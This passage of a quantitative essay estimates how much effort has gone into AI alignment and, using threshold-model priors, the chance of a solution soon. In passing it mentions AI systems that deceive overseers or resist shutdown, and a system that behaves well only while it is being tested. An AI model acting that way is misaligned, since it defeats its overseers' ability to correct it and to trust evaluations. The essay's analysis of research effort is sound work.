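A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the method useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. The commenter has a point about the early years, because the model makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI, before anyone had completed the steps AGI would need.

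Davidson addressed this by modelling AGI as several independent tasks, all of which people must finish. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years at about 25%. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with 100. His original treatment of the first trial was unrealistic, but correcting it changed the result by less than a factor of two. The result depends mainly on the 25%, which is still a judgement about the reference classes.

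A comment on Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, points out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in those classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson had already used this as a check. He supposed that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. A first-trial probability of 1/300 for each implies about 0.3 arrivals in the first ten years, which is within that limit, while the optimistic 1/50 implies 1.7. He put little trust in the exact numbers because it is hard to say which technologies belong on the list.

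### Leaving out unsolved problems

Davidson also warned that his list of ambitious technologies favoured fields that had succeeded, and he tried to allow for this in his conservative estimate. Cotton-Barratt's suggestion to find α by generalising from solved problems has the same flaw. Hard problems are more likely to be unsolved, so a reference class that leaves out unsolved problems makes success look too easy.

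Hisano and Sornette's conjectures give a rough idea of the error from counting only solved problems. They compared the times taken to solve the closed conjectures with an exponential curve that falls by 2% a year. That curve has a half-life of 35 years, about half the 69 years their model implies for all the conjectures, including open ones. Recent conjectures widen the gap, because one posed in 1990 could be on a list of problems solved by 2000 only if somebody solved it within ten years.

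For a Pareto prior, the estimator can correct the bias directly. If x is the smallest effort that could solve any of the problems, the best-fitting value is

α = number of solved problems / sum of ln(effort/x) over all problems

An unsolved problem adds the effort spent on it so far to the sum without adding to the number solved. Suppose x is 100 researcher-years, and people solved five problems after 200, 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 researcher-years. Three others are still open after 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000. The solved problems alone give an α of 0.40 and a 24% chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds. Including the open problems lowers α to 0.19 and the chance to 12%.

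The log-uniform prior can mislead even more if the estimator sets the upper bound at the hardest solved problem, which took 10,000 researcher-years in the example. An open problem that has received 5,000 would then be certain to be solved by the time that effort doubles. With a bound of 1,000,000, the chance is 13%. Two of the three open problems have received at least 10,000 researcher-years without being solved, so the bound of 10,000 is too low.

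### When one approach fails

Even a total in the right unit leaves out how researchers divided their effort. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who can pursue several approaches to a problem. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and only a valid one can succeed. The problem is either easy or hard, and valid approaches work faster on an easy one. The person doesn't know which approaches are valid or whether the problem is easy, so a failure could mean a flawed approach or a hard problem.

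In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds at an average rate of two per unit of time on an easy problem and one on a hard problem. The best plan is to work on the first approach for 1.06 units and then on a second for the same amount of time. If both fail, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 69%, and the expected rate of success for a third approach falls by 13%. Failure on one approach therefore lowers confidence in the others, including untried ones.

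The second failure also slightly raises the probability that the first approach was valid, from 41% to 43% by Wu's formulas. It suggests that the problem is hard, and a valid approach is more likely to fail on a hard problem. The solver therefore goes back and works on both approaches for a while before looking for a third. If the difficulty were known from the start, the best plan would never return to an abandoned approach.

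The same total effort can be strong or weak evidence of difficulty, depending on how many approaches it covers. With the same numbers, ten units of failed work spread equally over ten approaches raise the chance that the problem is hard from 50% to 98%. Ten units spent on a single approach leave it at 50%, because they show only that the approach was almost certainly flawed. The threshold model treats the two cases alike, so an estimator should record the number of distinct approaches as well as the total effort.

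## How much effort has gone into AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers disagree widely about how hard it is. Some expect present methods to be enough, while others fear that it will still be unsolved when somebody builds a system too powerful to correct. Cotton-Barratt designed the threshold model for problems like this, and enough people have tried to measure the field's size that we can work through an estimate.

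### Where alignment stops

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the field grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. Until recently most academics considered it a fringe subject. AI companies and non-profit groups now do a growing share of the work, so university records would miss much of it.

Almost all published counts cover AI safety, which is broader than alignment and has no agreed boundaries. ETO, which tracks research on emerging technologies, explains in *How we define AI safety* that it had to write its own definition because no journal or standard category determines what counts as AI safety research. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes the field as a coalition of camps whose priorities sometimes clash. Some researchers want to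 know whether models do what they are supposed to, and others worry about systems that deceive their overseers or resist being shut down. Critics think this second worry distracts from harms AI already causes, such as entrenching bias.

Job titles are also a poor guide to alignment effort. LinkedIn found that demand for AI-safety staff rose 91% in a year, according to Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…'AI 안전' 인력 찾는 기업들*. But LinkedIn's category includes technical research, policy writing and building safeguards into products, so we can infer little about alignment from the rise.

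Even some technical research is hard to classify. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. This makes models both more likely to do what users intend and easier to sell, so an engineer could work on it for either reason. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is ambiguous in the same way. The purpose rule, which counts only work done to solve the problem, is hard to apply to such cases.

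### Counting people

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022. For September 2025, he estimated 620 full-time equivalents at 68 active organisations, plus about 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimate below leaves out the non-technical group because few of its members are looking for a technical solution.

He found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool. He then looked at team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and used his judgement to estimate each organisation's size. He assumed each had been the same size since its founding. An exponential curve fitted to the resulting history grows by 21% a year.

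An increase from 300 to 620 in three years would be growth of 27% a year, but the two figures come from different lists. The second list includes older organisations that he had missed the first time, which also raised his figures for past years. One reader noticed that his estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 people to over 100. Based on such revisions, the reader thought the true total for 2025 could be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate.

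A member of a Berkeley research centre on the list objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do the same work without the label. The list gave the centre 10 FTEs, but he put the number at about 18. He also thought the list was missing many Chinese groups. It has one, with 10 FTEs, or less than 2% of the total, whereas authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 12% of the articles in ETO's *AI safety*. McAleese accepted much of this and noted that his figures left out people who divide their time between alignment and ordinary work on language models.

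Some errors inflate the count instead. The list includes training programmes and shared offices, and it has two entries for one organisation, one with 10 people and the other with 40.

The largest gap is probably at the AI companies. McAleese listed 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. In 2026 the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm used a broad definition that included temporary fellows and people who look for bugs in return for rewards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low, but none would give its own figure. Anthropic said safety work was spread across all its key teams.

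Glass.ai's count is the most recent, but it covers only four companies. Replacing McAleese's 85 company researchers with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total from 620 to about 900. Fellowships that train people for safety research will graduate an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If each spends three months on research, which is a guess, they would add 500 to 625 researcher-years that year, more than half of that 900. Beginners' work may be worth less, though.

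### From headcount to total effort

Growth of 21% a year is a continuous rate of 0.19, so L/g gives 620/0.19, or about 3,250 researcher-years by September 2025.

As a check, adding up the list itself gives a total of about 3,200 by the end of 2025, assuming every organisation opened halfway through its founding year and has always been its present size. The two results agree so closely partly because the growth rate comes from the same list.

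Assuming that each organisation's size stayed constant inflates the count for the early years. It gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards, which alone makes up 14% of the total. It also puts the field at 56 people in 2015, although someone who was around then remembers at most 30. If every organisation had instead grown steadily from nothing, the total would be only about 1,600. Including the missing academics and company staff would raise the total, so 3,250 is a reasonable middle figure for a narrow count.

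At the same growth rate, the total would reach about 4,000 by late 2026, and the list would have about 760 people on it. These are extrapolations, since nobody has updated the list.

### Counting money

Grants give a second estimate. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025, which adds up to about $566 million. Of this, $409 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Dividing the total by the graduate wage gives 4,400 effective researchers for that year, seven times McAleese's technical headcount.

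Most of this gap arises because, as with OpenAI, the graduate wage is far below what an AI researcher costs. At $400,000 a person, within the range McAleese assumed for AI companies, $566 million would pay for about 1,400 people. This is close to his figure of 1,100 technical and non-technical staff, and the estimate from spending should be higher than his because some grants pay for courses, events and computing.

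Four large funders had given AI safety about $430 million by 2023. Adding 2025 funding brings the total to about $1 billion, not counting 2024. At $400,000 per researcher-year, that would fund 2,500 researcher-years of all kinds, which is within a factor of two of the narrow count.

The figures for 2026 are much harder to use. Funders expect to give about $1.85 billion, more than three times as much as in 2025 and enough to pay 4,600 people for a year. Some of that money is counted twice because one fund gives through another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and one of its grants, of more than $70 million, covers two years. Adding the whole sum to the stock of past effort would also count work that hasn't been done yet.

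The boundary question is most extreme for investment in companies. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, has raised $8 billion. Its stated goal is a safe AI system that surpasses human abilities. At the graduate wage, $8 billion would pay for 60,000 effective researchers, 15 times the narrow total for the whole field. Much of the money is presumably unspent, and the company is trying to build a powerful system as well as align one. Counting all of it would therefore be absurd, but the purpose rule doesn't clearly exclude the company.

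### Counting papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. It classed 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety papers. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023 and 744 in 2025, and had reached 999 in 2026 with one of the three conferences still to come.

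Classifying the papers by topic shows how much each disputed area adds. The table assumes 1.5 researcher-years per paper, the middle of the range used earlier for ordinary papers.

| Topics included | Papers, running total | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight, monitoring, control, deception and theory of agents | 292 | 440 |
| Alignment training, which should include human feedback | 749 | 1,100 |
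| Interpretability | 1,406 | 2,100 |
| Robustness to attack, red-teaming and safeguards | 2,189 | 3,300 |
| All other safety topics | 2,328 | 3,500 |

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The total grows eightfold from the first row to the last, and the largest increases come from adding work whose purpose people dispute. The last figure is close to McAleese's only by coincidence, because the two methods count different people. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text could be checked had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the recent growth comes from researchers without such links, whom McAleese's list would mostly miss.

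Counting conference papers also misses a lot of safety research, because these conferences accept only 20% to 30% of submissions and much of the work appears in workshops, reports and blog posts. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* searched more widely and found a much larger number, about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, though this was still only about 2% of all AI research. ETO used a deliberately broad definition that includes security, and its classifier sometimes lets in articles that don't belong.

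According to ETO's newer figures, American organisations produced 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. The number of articles per year had earlier been growing by about 33% annually. If the total has kept growing at that rate, it is about 95,000 in late 2026. At 1.5 researcher-years per article, that is about 140,000 researcher-years. If we guess that a fifth of these articles are about making systems do what people intend, the broad total is roughly 30,000 researcher-years. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

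### Adding unpublished work and AI agents

Company publications are a poor guide to company effort. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* collected 378 research outputs, on all subjects, that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had listed publicly. Even if all of them had been about safety and had taken two researcher-years each, they would total about 760 researcher-years. The 373 people Glass.ai counted would do that much work in about two years.

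A better correction, shown in the next table, starts by adding to the headcount the 288 company staff whom Glass.ai found and McAleese did not. It assumes that their number grew by 21% a year, like the rest of the field. The companies said Glass.ai's count was too low, so the table then adds another 373 people, on the assumption that Glass.ai found only half of the company staff. The fourth row adds the roughly 1,700 conference papers with no link to a safety organisation.

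| Work included | Researcher-years added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's list, extended to late 2026 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Company staff in Glass.ai's count | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| Company staff it may have missed | 2,000 | 7,500 |
| Conference papers from outside safety organisations | 2,600 | 10,100 |
| AI agents, over the past year | 500 to 3,900 | 10,600 to 14,000 |

The row for AI agents uses the self-reported productivity gains given earlier, from 1.4 times to about 4 times. The people in the first three rows supplied about 1,300 researcher-years over the past year, so gains of that size would add the equivalent of 500 to 3,900 more. The top of the range is too high because it assumes that everyone had the largest gain for the whole year. Agents can also run many experiments without bringing anyone closer to a solution. But this row will grow quickly if agents take over more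 of the work, and within a few years it could be larger than all the other rows combined.

None of these totals includes computing power. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to an alignment team in 2023, but Mint notes that the team was gone within a year. To include computing, an estimator would need to know how much the team used, which can't be inferred from OpenAI's promise.

### The chance of a solution

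The table applies the log-uniform formula to the narrow total of 4,000 researcher-years and the broad total of 30,000. It uses an upper bound of one million, between two and three times the high figure for Apollo, and assumes that total effort keeps growing by 21% a year.

| | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Effort so far, researcher-years | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Chance that the next researcher-year succeeds | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 105,000 |
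| Chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds | 13% | 20% |
| Chance of a solution in the next year | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Chance of a solution by the end of 2030 | 14% | 23% |
| Median difficulty, researcher-years | 63,000 | 173,000 |

The broad count makes a solution look nearer only because the bound is unchanged. If one million is a guess about work aimed directly at alignment, the broad count needs a higher bound. With a bound 250 times past effort, as in the narrow case, the broad count also gives a 3.5% chance of a solution in the next year.

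The bound is a guess in either case. Lowering it to 100,000 raises the narrow estimate for the next year from 3.5% to 5.9%, and raising it to ten million lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The growth rate matters more. If the surge in grants led people to do as much work in one year as in all previous years combined, the chance for that year would be 13%.

The historical tallies offer a rough check. On the high figures, with protein structure prediction counted under the purpose rule, the solved problems took these amounts:

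- Fermat's Last Theorem: 1,000 researcher-years
- the classification of finite simple groups: 2,700
- protein structure prediction: 5,400
- the design of the atomic bomb: 12,000
- Apollo: 380,000

Alignment has received more work than the first two on the narrow count, and more than all but Apollo on the broad one. It may still be far from solved, because all five are famous successes, and a problem that remains unsolved after more work than most of them took may be harder.

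Fitting a Pareto distribution to the five problems, with 100 researcher-years as the smallest possible difficulty, gives an α of 0.22. Adding alignment as a sixth problem, still unsolved after 4,000 researcher-years, lowers α to 0.19. The chance that the next doubling of effort solves alignment is then 12%, almost the same as under the log-uniform prior. Using 30,000 researcher-years instead changes this chance by less than one percentage point. Five cases are far too few to estimate α reliably. The list also leaves out every other open problem, so the true chance is probably lower.

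### Whether alignment has a threshold

All this assumes that alignment is a single problem that is either solved or unsolved. Singh points out that testing can reveal failures but can't prove that none are left. Alignment doesn't yet have an equivalent of the referees who check mathematical proofs or the laboratory measurements used to check predicted protein structures.

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough and saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If Garriga-Alonso is right, effort has already come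 close to D, and a median of 63,000 researcher-years is far too high. Yudkowsky and others think the hardest part is still to come. We can't use the threshold model to determine who is right, because it assumes that everyone can see whether the problem is solved.

An estimator can get around this by choosing a narrower goal that can be tested. Specialists might agree in advance on a kind of system, the conditions it must work in, and how often it may act against its users' intentions. The estimator would then count only work towards that goal. But the test has to be good, and a system that recognised it might behave well only while being tested.

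Another option is to treat alignment as several problems that must all be solved, which can greatly lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose there are two problems, each with half of the 4,000 researcher-years of past effort and the same upper bound of one million. The next doubling of effort has an 11% chance of solving each problem but only about a 1% chance of solving both, compared with 13% if alignment is a single problem.

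Some of the parts may already be largely solved, which would raise the estimate again. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn to understand human values. Language models have since gained much of this understanding from the human writing used to train them. This suggests that one of the most useful advances for alignment came from people who wanted better language models. Under the purpose rule, none of their work counts, so a careful tally of alignment researchers would not have helped predict that advance.

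Researchers may also need to solve alignment again for each new generation of AI systems, much as each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip was a separate problem. But unlike with chips, there is no record of the effort each generation took, because it isn't clear that anyone has solved alignment for even one.

### Whether work on weak systems counts

A more basic objection is that nobody has yet tried to align the systems that people worry about most, because those systems don't exist. A method that keeps today's models honest could fail on one that can outwit its supervisors. For most of the 2010s, many researchers thought they might have to get alignment right on the first try. If so, past work was preparation rather than a series of failed attempts, and the lack of a solution so far is almost no evidence about D. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on the reference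 class.

The argument for counting this work is that AI has improved gradually, so each generation resembles the one before. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, argues that safeguards can evolve step by step with the models. Garriga-Alonso thinks researchers can fail many times and learn from it, because no new model will be so far ahead that its developer gains a decisive advantage. Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave, so they can study misalignment and test remedies where they can measure success and failure. Yudkowsky worries that there won't be enough time to learn this way before far more capable systems arrive.

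People disagree about how much a year of work on weak systems is worth compared with a year on strong ones. A constant discount mostly cancels out, because it shrinks past work and next year's work by the same proportion. If a year on weak systems is worth a quarter of a year on strong ones, the narrow total falls from 4,000 to 1,000 units. With the bound at one million units, the chance of a solution in the next year then drops only from 3.5% to 2.8%.

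The discount matters much more if it suddenly disappears. If strong systems arrived next year and all the work on them counted in full, that work would add about 840 researcher-years to the 1,000 units and raise the chance of a solution that year to about 9%. This would not help anyone who needs the solution before those systems arrive.
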